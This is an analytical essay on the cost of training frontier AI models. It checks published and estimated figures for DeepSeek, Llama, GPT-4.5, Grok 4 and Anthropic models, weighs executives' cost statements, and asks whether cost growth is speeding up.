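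That is 35 percent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary level of utilisation. This level should have been easier to reach because DeepSeek did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with general formulas for training compute, predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concludes that V3 follows the usual scaling laws. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's token count, which outsiders can't verify, although they can verify the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model.

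DeepSeek-V3 was cheaper to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because it needed fewer operations. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3. The two companies got nearly the same amount of computation from each chip-hour, so Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse.

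### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025 but gave no training cost until September, when *Nature* published a revised paper. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Of this, $82,000 went to R1 itself, $10,000 to creating training data and $202,000 to R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with reinforcement learning.

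DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so R1's $294,000 covers only the additional training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds this to the roughly $6 million for V3. Using V3's published cost, the total is $5.87 million, excluding the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips.

ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* uses the $294,000 to argue against a forecast that training a new model could cost $100 billion. The comparison is useless because the $294,000 covers only the last 5 percent of one small model's training cost, while the forecast is for the largest future runs.

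### Other cheap models

Developers of other cheap models have published similar figures, and these also cover very different things.

MiniMax put the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model at $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which compiles developers' disclosures. The company used 512 H800s for three weeks. But MiniMax started from an existing model and first trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses 46 billion parameters per token, so the extra pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, this would have cost $3.4 million, more than six times the published figure.

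The same compilation lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3 cost. Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones training models cheaply, and OpenAI trained this one while it was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on other runs.

The $20 million figure published for Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, is too high to be the cost of one run. VentureBeat reports that Arcee committed that sum to a single 33-day run on 2,048 Nvidia B300s. That would be $12 per chip-hour, a very high price even for a chip that VentureBeat describes as twice as fast as the previous generation. According to Arcee, as quoted by Interconnects, the $20 million paid for four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. At $4 per chip-hour, twice the usual H100 price, the 33-day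 run would have cost about $6.5 million.

Some widely repeated figures don't come from the developer. Press reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that chief executive Yang Zhilin called this "not an official number" and said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

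### What company filings add

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute in stock-market filings, so the shares that Denain and Wu estimate for final runs can be converted into dollars:

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Models counted | Released January to December 2025 | Released October 2024 to September 2025 |
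| Share for final runs | 22.6 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Implied cost of final runs | $32 million | $27 million |

The model dates are three months later than the spending dates because companies pay for training before they release a model.

Only the research totals come from the filings. The $32 million and $27 million are outside estimates, like most figures for American models, and each covers a year's worth of models. Denain and Wu attribute about 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs to Hailuo 02, a video generator, but their 90 percent range for its cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, or $17 million for all its other releases.

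MiniMax's research total is also in doubt. Elsewhere, Epoch AI cites a page of the prospectus for a total of $142 million in the first three quarters of 2025. This conflicts with the $141 million for four quarters unless the two totals use different definitions. If the missing quarter was like the others, the yearly total was about $190 million, and final runs took 17 percent of it. The $32 million for final runs would not change, because it doesn't depend on the filing.

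Even with these doubts, the filings show that M1's advertised cost of $0.53 million was less than half a percent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. But they also confirm that these companies work on a much smaller scale than OpenAI. The final training runs for all of MiniMax's releases in a year cost about a twelfth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

### Record cost and the cost of a fixed capability

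The growth rates in the earlier sections describe the cost of the largest runs at each date. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is a different quantity, and it falls over time. GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and V3 show both movements, here at cloud prices:

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Later model | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the largest runs of its time | $79 million | GPT-4.5, February 2025: $390 million | Rises 2.3 times |
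| A model at least as good as GPT-4 | $79 million | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: $5.6 million | Falls 4.5 times |

The second row assumes that V3 is at least as good as GPT-4. DeepSeek's tests support this, since they put V3 roughly level with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. V3 scored 59 percent to GPT-4o's 50 on difficult science questions, but 25 percent to GPT-4o's 38 on a test of factual knowledge.

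DeepSeek-V3 cost about 14 times less to train than GPT-4 because it used 6.4 times fewer operations and each dollar bought 2.2 times as many of them. The increase in operations per dollar works out to a factor of 1.6 a year, in line with the general improvement in chips and utilisation. Better model design, data and training methods reduced the number of operations.

Neither improvement forces a developer to spend less. OpenAI could have used them to train a model like V3 for $5.6 million, or to get more out of a $390 million run. At V3's cost per operation, $390 million buys 70 times V3's training compute. Record costs will keep rising as long as developers prefer training a better model to matching the last one for less money.

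The fall of 4.5 times a year is an illustration based on two models, not a measured trend. It could overstate the improvement, because GPT-4 may have been an inefficient way to reach its level of performance even in 2023, or understate it, because V3 was probably better than GPT-4.

DeepSeek's next generation included one model that took more compute to train than V3 and one that took less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes both models, each trained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens. The larger, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times V3's compute. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and needed about a quarter less compute than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks.

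### How cheap models could still matter

The top-ten rule used to measure the trend selects models by training compute. V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release, so it almost certainly didn't qualify. The measured cost could keep rising even if most good models became cheap to train, as long as a few developers still paid for very large runs. A sample chosen by performance would include V3 and show slower growth. The published trend is therefore a poor guide to what a company must spend to offer a competitive model.

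Cheap models could also make the largest runs less profitable. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning. The Decoder lists its price at $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. xAI may have spent $490 million on the training run for Grok 4. If a rival can sell a model nearly as good for a ninth of the price within six months, a developer that spends that much has to earn at least $80 million a month to recover the cost before its lead disappears. Investors might reasonably refuse to fund the next, larger run.

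This is a serious argument about future spending, but there is little sign of the effect so far. Grok 4 came out seven months after V3, though xAI had probably committed to the chips for it before V3 appeared. Anthropic's spending is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and the company's own filing implies at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. These totals include much more than final training runs, but they don't suggest that cheaply trained competitors have led Anthropic to spend less.

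Cheap models may also depend on expensive ones. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours, copy methods that others have tested, or train on a leading model's output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. If cheap models do depend on leading ones, a fall in the cost of catching up doesn't reduce the cost of advancing the frontier.

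The spending shares only weakly support this explanation. A follower that skips much of the experimentation should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent. The Decoder also notes that DeepSeek's V4 report does not confirm the frequent suspicion that the company distils from GPT or Claude.

There is better evidence that Chinese developers kept their runs small because they lacked chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was export bans on advanced chips, never money. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). Neither statement suggests that these companies considered larger runs pointless. DeepSeek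 tripled the compute of its largest model between V3 and V4-Pro. At V3's cost per operation, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million.

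## How far can executives' statements about training costs be trusted?

DeepSeek published the chip-hours behind its $5.576 million training cost estimate, so outsiders could check the calculation. American executives usually give a round number without showing a calculation. Researchers and journalists quote these numbers anyway, because executives can see company bills that outsiders can't.

The value of an executive's statement about training costs depends on whether it describes a finished, current or future run, and on what the number covers, which speakers rarely make clear. The table lists some widely quoted statements by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta.

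| Date | Speaker | Figure | Kind of statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amodei | Top models cost "about $100M" | Finished runs | Unclear |
| September 2023 | Amodei | "On the order of $1B" in 2024, up to $10B in 2025 | Forecast | Unclear |
| April 2024 | Amodei | "Closer in cost to $1 billion" | Runs under way | Unclear |
| April 2024 | Amodei | "$5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026 | Forecast | Unclear |
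| June 2024 | Amodei | $10 billion and $100 billion by "maybe 2027" | Forecast | Unclear |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | "Hundreds of millions of dollars" for Llama 3 | Finished runs | Computing, but unclear how much of it |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | "Almost 10x more" for Llama 4 | Forecast | Training compute |
| Late 2024 | Amodei | "Roughly 1 billion scale" | Finished runs and runs under way | A run, a cluster or a yearly budget |
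| January 2025 | Amodei | "A few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Finished run | Final run |

Executives' figures for finished models are within a factor of about three of outside estimates. Their forecasts have been much too high, at least if they referred to the cost of a single training run.

### The $100 million models of 2023

Amodei gave the earliest of these figures in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, "plus or minus a factor of 2". That range, $50 million to $200 million, includes the cloud-price estimate for GPT-4 ($79 million) but starts just above the amortized one ($40 million). By April 2024 he had widened the margin to a factor of "two or three", which covers both estimates.

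This is a good fit, but Amodei was talking about the whole industry, and Anthropic had not trained GPT-4. He introduced the figure with "By all accounts" and declined to give exact numbers. Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million had been public for five months by then, so Amodei may have been passing on the same information.

### Did a billion-dollar run come in 2024?

The statement that researchers cite most comes from Dario Amodei's April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes Amodei as saying that models then in training, for release later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion".

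Cottier and colleagues cite this twice, as a sign that a billion-dollar run might come sooner than their trend suggests. They take the figure to be the amortized cost of a single run, though Amodei didn't specify that. They also write that developers might spend "up to ten billion-dollar training runs" in the next two years, which could mean ten runs at a billion dollars each, but Amodei was talking about models that cost $5 billion or $10 billion apiece.

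OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fits his description well. OpenAI probably started training it a month after the interview and released it the following February. The run cost an estimated $390 million, with an 80 percent range of about $200 million to $750 million, and Grok 3 probably cost about the same. On a logarithmic scale, both costs are closer to $1 billion than to $100 million, since the midpoint is $316 million. But $1 billion was about two and a half times too high as a figure for the final run.

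The stated figure would be nearly right for the full cost of developing GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's experiments and failed runs raised the compute by the median factor of 2.2, its development cost about $860 million.

Nobody can check whether Amodei had an Anthropic model in mind. He later said the company trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometime between late January and late April 2024, for tens of millions of dollars. So either a larger Anthropic model was also in training when he spoke to Klein, or he was describing other companies' runs, which he would have known about only indirectly.

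### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In September 2023, Amodei expected models costing "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025. He made a similar forecast in June 2024 on Nicolai Tangen's podcast (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024). ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model* reports him saying that training costs would reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

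The most expensive run of 2025 with a detailed public estimate is Grok 4, at $490 million. Even if it used twice the estimated chip-hours, it would have cost less than $1 billion. A larger run may have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose so little, but it would have to cost about six times as much as Grok 4 to reach $3 billion.

A broader definition of cost doesn't rescue the whole series of figures:

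| | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4.5, early 2025 | Grok 4, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run at cloud prices | $79 million | $390 million | $490 million |
| Whole development, at 2.2 times the run | $170 million | $860 million | $1.1 billion |
| Hardware | $800 million | $3.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Amodei's figure for such models | $100 million | About $1 billion | Several billion, perhaps $10 billion |

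The hardware row is based on 63,000 Nvidia H100s for GPT-4.5 and an assumed 100,000 for Grok 4, at $60,500 each including servers and networking. Hardware cost matches the forecast for 2025 but is eight times too high for 2023. Development cost matches the first two figures but is well below the last.

### A run, a cluster or a year's budget?

Amodei's remarks in late 2024 show how easily the definition of training cost can shift. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he guesses that most frontier companies "are operating in roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three". He expects a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. For 2027, he mentions ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters".

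Data Center Dynamics reported this as being about the size of data-centre clusters, while Marketing AI Institute took the figures up to 2026 as the cost of a single training run. In the worked example at the start, the cluster cost sixteen times as much as the amortized cost of a 90-day run on it, so at that ratio a $100 billion cluster would imply a run of about $6 billion. In June Amodei had given $100 billion as the cost of training a model, so the later remark may have been a much more modest forecast for the same year.

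The numbers Dario Amodei gave Lex Fridman may be better read as what a company spends on research computing in a year. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion in 2025, which fits his "a few billion", and the company's filing implies a rate of nearly $12 billion a year in the first half of 2026, which also matches what he told Fridman.

Amodei used the cost of a model in this broad sense in mid-2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. He imagined a developer that spends $100 million on a model in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, with each model earning twice its cost in the following year. The developer loses $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion in those years, although every model makes a profit. Amodei calculates these losses by subtracting only the new model's cost from the year's revenue, which treats that cost as all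 of the company's spending.

He called the example "cartoonish" and declined to make specific claims about how quickly models pay for themselves. The sequence is therefore useless as evidence of what any run cost, even though its first two numbers resemble his earlier statements. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described models that cost "100 million, a billion, $10 billion to train, which now we're getting to", a range too broad to test because it would fit almost any large run.

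### Zuckerberg on Llama

Zuckerberg's statements are easier to check because Meta published the chip-hours for its Llama models. In July 2024, he put the computing cost of the Llama 3 models at "hundreds of millions of dollars" and expected future models to take "billions and many billions", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Daily Maverick, *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024).

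The three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million H100-hours in total, according to the model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $79 million. Reaching even $200 million would take a price of $5.09 per chip-hour, close to the $5.40 implied by Stanford HAI's estimate for the largest model. Experiments could also explain the difference if they brought the total to 2.5 times the cost of the final runs. So could counting the full price of the hardware, since the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train the largest model would have cost about $990 million with servers and networking. Including the Llama 3 models that Meta had released in April would also raise the total. Zuckerberg's figure is believable, but without knowing what it covers, we can't tell whether the final runs cost $79 million or three times that.

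About a week later, he told investors on an earnings call that the compute used to train Llama 4 would "likely be almost 10x more" than for Llama 3 (Fortune, 2024). This forecast appears to have been far too high, even though it was about his own company's next model.

Meta first released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives their pre-training as 7.38 million H100-hours, a fifth of the Llama 3.1 total. Meta said the much larger Behemoth was "still training". An estimate in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* puts Behemoth at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 percent more than Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 20 percent utilisation, which implies about 35 million chip-hours. Together, the three Llama 4 models would then have taken about 42 million chip-hours, slightly more than Llama 3.1.

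The forum estimate could be too low. It assumes 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 54 megawatts at peak, while Stanford HAI puts Behemoth's power draw at more than 100 megawatts. But even if Behemoth had taken 200 million chip-hours, as many as Grok 3, the Llama 4 family would have used only about five times as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1.

Zuckerberg warned on the call that later model generations were "hard to predict", and he was explaining why Meta should build computing capacity early. A company can plan capacity for a training run ten times larger and then use it for something else.

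### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost

The most clearly specified figure in the table comes from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that he had not seen this shared before.

Amodei was describing a finished run at his own company. In the essay, he distinguishes the cost of training one model from a company's much higher research spending, and he denies that a larger or more expensive model was involved in Sonnet's training. That rules out Anthropic having made Sonnet look cheap by doing the expensive work in an earlier model.

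The figure is also consistent with what outsiders know about similar models. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilisation, that buys 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a month before Sonnet, used 1 to 5 × 10²⁵.

Amodei had a reason to prefer a low number. He was arguing that DeepSeek-V3 was an ordinary step in a steady fall in costs, and so no reason to relax US restrictions on chip exports to China. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, which would make a model like Sonnet three or four times cheaper by the time of DeepSeek's run. He allows another factor of two because he considers V3 the weaker model, so he would expect V3 to cost about eight times less. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $50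 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper, which fits his argument. If Sonnet had cost $300 million, V3 would have been 54 times cheaper and his argument would have failed.

An outright false figure still seems unlikely, because many Anthropic employees would know the real one. The incentive is a better reason to question what the figure covers, such as whether it includes failed attempts at the same run.

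### Why the forecasts ran high

Large forecasts help a company that needs to raise money. Amodei made his in 2023 on the website of a venture capital firm and in 2024 on the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Large forecasts may also discourage competitors. Tangen remarked that "not many people" could take part in such an expensive race, and Amodei replied that smaller companies would find other roles. Zuckerberg had to justify billions of dollars in extra spending to Meta's investors.

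Low costs later became useful to Anthropic, once it was competing with companies that could spend more. In late 2025, when Anthropic was promoting its efficiency, Amodei told Fortune that announcements of huge infrastructure deals were "kind of frothy" and that businesses should avoid "setting cash on fire".

These incentives probably don't explain most of the error. Amodei's forecasts match Anthropic's later research budgets, and Zuckerberg openly said there was "a meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding. It seems more likely that both expected the money to go into larger pre-training runs, just before reinforcement learning made smaller models more attractive. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* also quotes Amodei telling Tangen about scaling in 2024, "I can't predict it."

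### Which statements can serve as data

An executive's figure can serve as a data point if it comes from the company that trained the model, refers to a specific finished model and clearly covers the training run. Of the statements here, only the one about Claude 3.5 Sonnet qualifies, and it should be entered as a range of $20 million to $50 million. It belongs in a series on mid-sized models, because a line from the industry's $100 million in 2023 to Sonnet in 2024 would make frontier training appear to be getting cheaper.

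Statements about finished models can set loose bounds even when it's unclear which costs they include. Zuckerberg's "hundreds of millions" is a reasonable upper limit for the final runs of Llama 3.1, since those runs cost less than the total if his figure also covered other expenses. Altman's "more than $100 million" is a lower limit for GPT-4, but only for whichever cost he had in mind.

Amodei's claims about runs under way are informed guesses about the industry, most useful as a check on outside estimates. His figure of $1 billion at the end of 2024, give or take a factor of three, implies a range of $330 million to $3 billion. This range and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 can both be right if the largest runs at the time cost between $330 million and $750 million. If he meant the cost of a run, that is some reason to think the true figure is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range.

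Forecasts don't belong in a cost series. The figures Amodei gave in September 2023 rise from $100 million to $10 billion in two years, or tenfold a year, whereas the cloud-price estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply growth of 2.2 times a year. His forecasts have better predicted a leading company's spending on research computing, of which the final training run is only a small part.

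## Is cost growth speeding up or slowing down?

The record cost of a training run has probably kept growing about 2.4-fold a year, with no clear speedup or slowdown. The evidence is thin because no outsider has published a cost estimate for a record run since Grok 4 in July 2025. Claims of acceleration mostly compare two different groups of models. Claims of a slowdown depend on Grok 4 still holding the record, which it may appear to do only because developers have stopped publishing details.

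### Signs of acceleration

Large language models show steady cost growth or a slight slowdown. Cost grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 it grew by a factor of 2.9 a year on the published figures, or 2.4 if both models are priced by the same method. Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5 a year is higher than the older rate of 2.4, but this is weak evidence of acceleration because the older rate covers models of all kinds since late 2015, while the newer one probably covers language models since 2020.

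Growth looks slower before GPT-3 because AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive. The estimated cost of the most expensive systems tripled between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, a rate of 1.5 times a year. A series without the Go programs wouldn't show this slow period, which makes growth appear to accelerate around 2020.

The 3.5 figure is also poor evidence about 2026. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that growth takes 5.7 years, so a series that began in early 2020 would end in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If Epoch derived its cost rate from this compute trend, the rate mostly describes runs up to Grok 4.

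The growth of the largest data centres is a better reason to suspect that cost growth is speeding up. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives cost growth of about 2.2 times a year, compared with 1.9 times in the supercomputer data.

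This is a mild acceleration at most. The newer series follows only the single largest site, while the older one fits a trend to ten machines at a time, including government systems. If each record run occupied the largest site for the same number of days, the cost of a record run would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year, slightly below the old trend.

### A record that has stood since July 2025

The main evidence of a slowdown is that Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings. The list is undated and may be out of date, since its largest data centre has the capacity of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch's November 2026 dashboard includes one with the capacity of 1.5 million. But in Poleg's chart of Epoch's cost estimates, the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is consistent with that run being Grok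 4.

If no later run cost more than Grok 4's $490 million, the growth rate since GPT-4 has been falling ever since Grok 4 came out:

| End of the period | Growth per year since GPT-4, with Grok 4 still the record |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.9 times |
| December 2025 | 2.5 times |
| July 2026 | 2.1 times |
| December 2026 | 2.0 times |
| December 2027 | 1.7 times |

Every row uses the same two cost estimates, $40 million and $490 million, and only the date changes. The calculated growth rate always falls as time passes without a more expensive run entering the data. This fall is evidence of a slowdown only if such a run would have appeared in the data had it happened.

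If cost growth has sped up since 2025, public data probably wouldn't show it. Epoch AI's projections of the number of large models rely on publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate, which it describes as a subset of all models. If OpenAI trained a $2 billion model tomorrow without publishing the number of chips or the length of the run, the highest cost recorded in such data wouldn't rise until someone managed to estimate the size of the run.

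Epoch projects that around 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. At 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $160 million. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the only models with cost estimates well above that. So either the number of large runs has fallen far behind the projection, or most of them have no public cost estimate.

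Grok 4's cost record is another reason to suspect missing runs, because xAI has less computing capacity than Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million and OpenAI about 1.7 million. OpenAI's whole capacity could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about six days. xAI probably has fewer customers to serve, so it can use a larger share of its chips for training. Even so, it would be surprising if neither larger company had trained a more expensive model in over a year.

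Developers may also have simply stopped making their runs larger. In late 2024, according to Transformer, larger pre-training runs were reportedly no longer improving models enough to justify the cost. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. This explanation fits 2025 fairly well but is less convincing for 2026, when developers had far more chips.

### What a record run should cost by December 2026

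GPT-4's release in March 2023 is three and three-quarter years before December 2026. Starting from its cost of $40 million, each growth rate implies a different record:

| Growth per year | Implied record, December 2026 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | $230 million | Half |
| 2.0 times | $540 million | 1.1 times |
| 2.4 times | $1.1 billion | 2.2 times |
| 2.9 times | $2.2 billion | 4.4 times |
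| 3.5 times | $4.4 billion | 9 times |

The 2.0 and 2.9 rows are the ends of the 90 percent interval that Cottier and colleagues gave for their estimate of 2.4 times a year. With Grok 4 as the most expensive run, growth since GPT-4 has been at the very bottom of that interval. Pricing Grok 4 by the method they used for GPT-4 lowers its cost to about $300 million and growth to 1.7 times a year, clearly below the interval. If Grok 4 is still the most expensive run, cost growth has slowed.

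The two higher rates can be compared with the capacity of the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If an H100-hour costs $2, the same amount of computation on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips costs about $1.11, or 1.8 times less. At that price, a $1.1 billion run would use all of Colossus 2 for 27 days, and a $4.4 billion run would use it for 110 days.

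The first of these is easy to imagine. The second would occupy the world's largest data centre for longer than GPT-4's training run, with no capacity left for experiments or customers. It would also need the site at its present size, which was still a target in May 2026. A developer could spread the work over several sites. Chip rental prices have also risen by about 30 percent in 2026, so $4.4 billion would pay for a run of 85 days. Growth of 3.5 times a year is therefore physically possible, but it would require an extraordinary commitment to one model.

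### How fast company spending has grown

Companies' total spending on computing is better documented than spending on any single training run, because Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public. It filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* gives the filing's figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes an earlier draft, which gives the total for 2025, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the earliest and latest figures.

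| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | As a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | About $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $18 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $40 billion |

The 2024 figure is inferred from Reuters' description of 2025 as a threefold increase. Over the whole period, Epoch AI puts growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold a year for OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

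Both companies' spending is therefore growing faster than 2.4 times a year. If the cost of their largest runs has grown at the same pace, the trend has sped up. At Anthropic, research computing has grown faster than the total. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion a year later, 4.9 times as much.

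Some of that growth has little to do with training, since internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Higher prices also raise spending without adding compute. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which may include a large premium, according to Epoch AI. According to the filing, compute bought at short notice "typically carries a higher cost per unit".

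### From total spending to a single run

A company's largest training run can't have cost more than the company spent on research compute, but that total is far too high to serve as an estimate of the run's cost. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went to final training runs. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that $500 million, at an estimated $390 million, so the $5 billion total was about 13 times the estimated cost of the largest run.

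Anthropic's figures have the same gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses one pool of chips for training, research and serving paying customers, and hasn't explained how it divides them up. The estimates from the filing separate these uses only roughly and aren't broken down by model.

The totals still help show how much of a company's research compute each trend would require. GPT-4.5 took about 8 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The next table shows what share the implied record runs would take in 2026. It assumes that two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending through September went to research, as in the first half of the year, and that half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion goes to research. Research spending through September pays mainly for models released by December, because models come out about three months after the spending.

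| Company and period | Research compute | Share for a $1.1 billion run | Share for a $4.4 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $12.6 billion | 8 percent | 35 percent |
| OpenAI, all of 2026 | $25 billion | 4 percent | 18 percent |

If costs follow the 2.4x-per-year trend, a training run would take about half the share of OpenAI's research budget that GPT-4.5 took. At Anthropic, it would take the same share as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI. A run on the 3.5x-per-year trend would take two to four times the GPT-4.5 share. Either company could afford that, but it would have to put much more of its research budget into one model than OpenAI did in 2024.

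If the largest run still takes 8 percent of a company's computing budget, it costs about $1 billion at Anthropic and $2 billion at OpenAI. The cost would then have grown 2.3 to 2.8 times a year since GPT-4. But the share may well have fallen. OpenAI's computing budget grew quickly in 2025 while its flagship run probably shrank, so GPT-5 must have taken a much smaller share than GPT-4.5. If the share is now 4 percent, the cost has grown 2.0 to 2.4 times a year since GPT-4.

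This is the best evidence available for 2026, but it depends on a share measured at one company in one year. The share is also of dollars rather than operations. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so a final run's share of operations is larger than its share of spending. Developers could quickly change the share in either direction. A company that finds a promising design might spend a quarter of its budget training it, while one that gets better results from many small experiments might never train a record model again.

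### Chips, money and pauses

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did just after ChatGPT's release. The total computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first shipped in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, is widely available.

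Spending on AI chips has grown about 1.7 times a year, which is the 2.5-times annual growth divided by the yearly gain in performance per dollar. The cost of a record run grows faster, at 2.4 times a year, so record runs take a larger share of the world's chip spending every year, and this can't continue forever.

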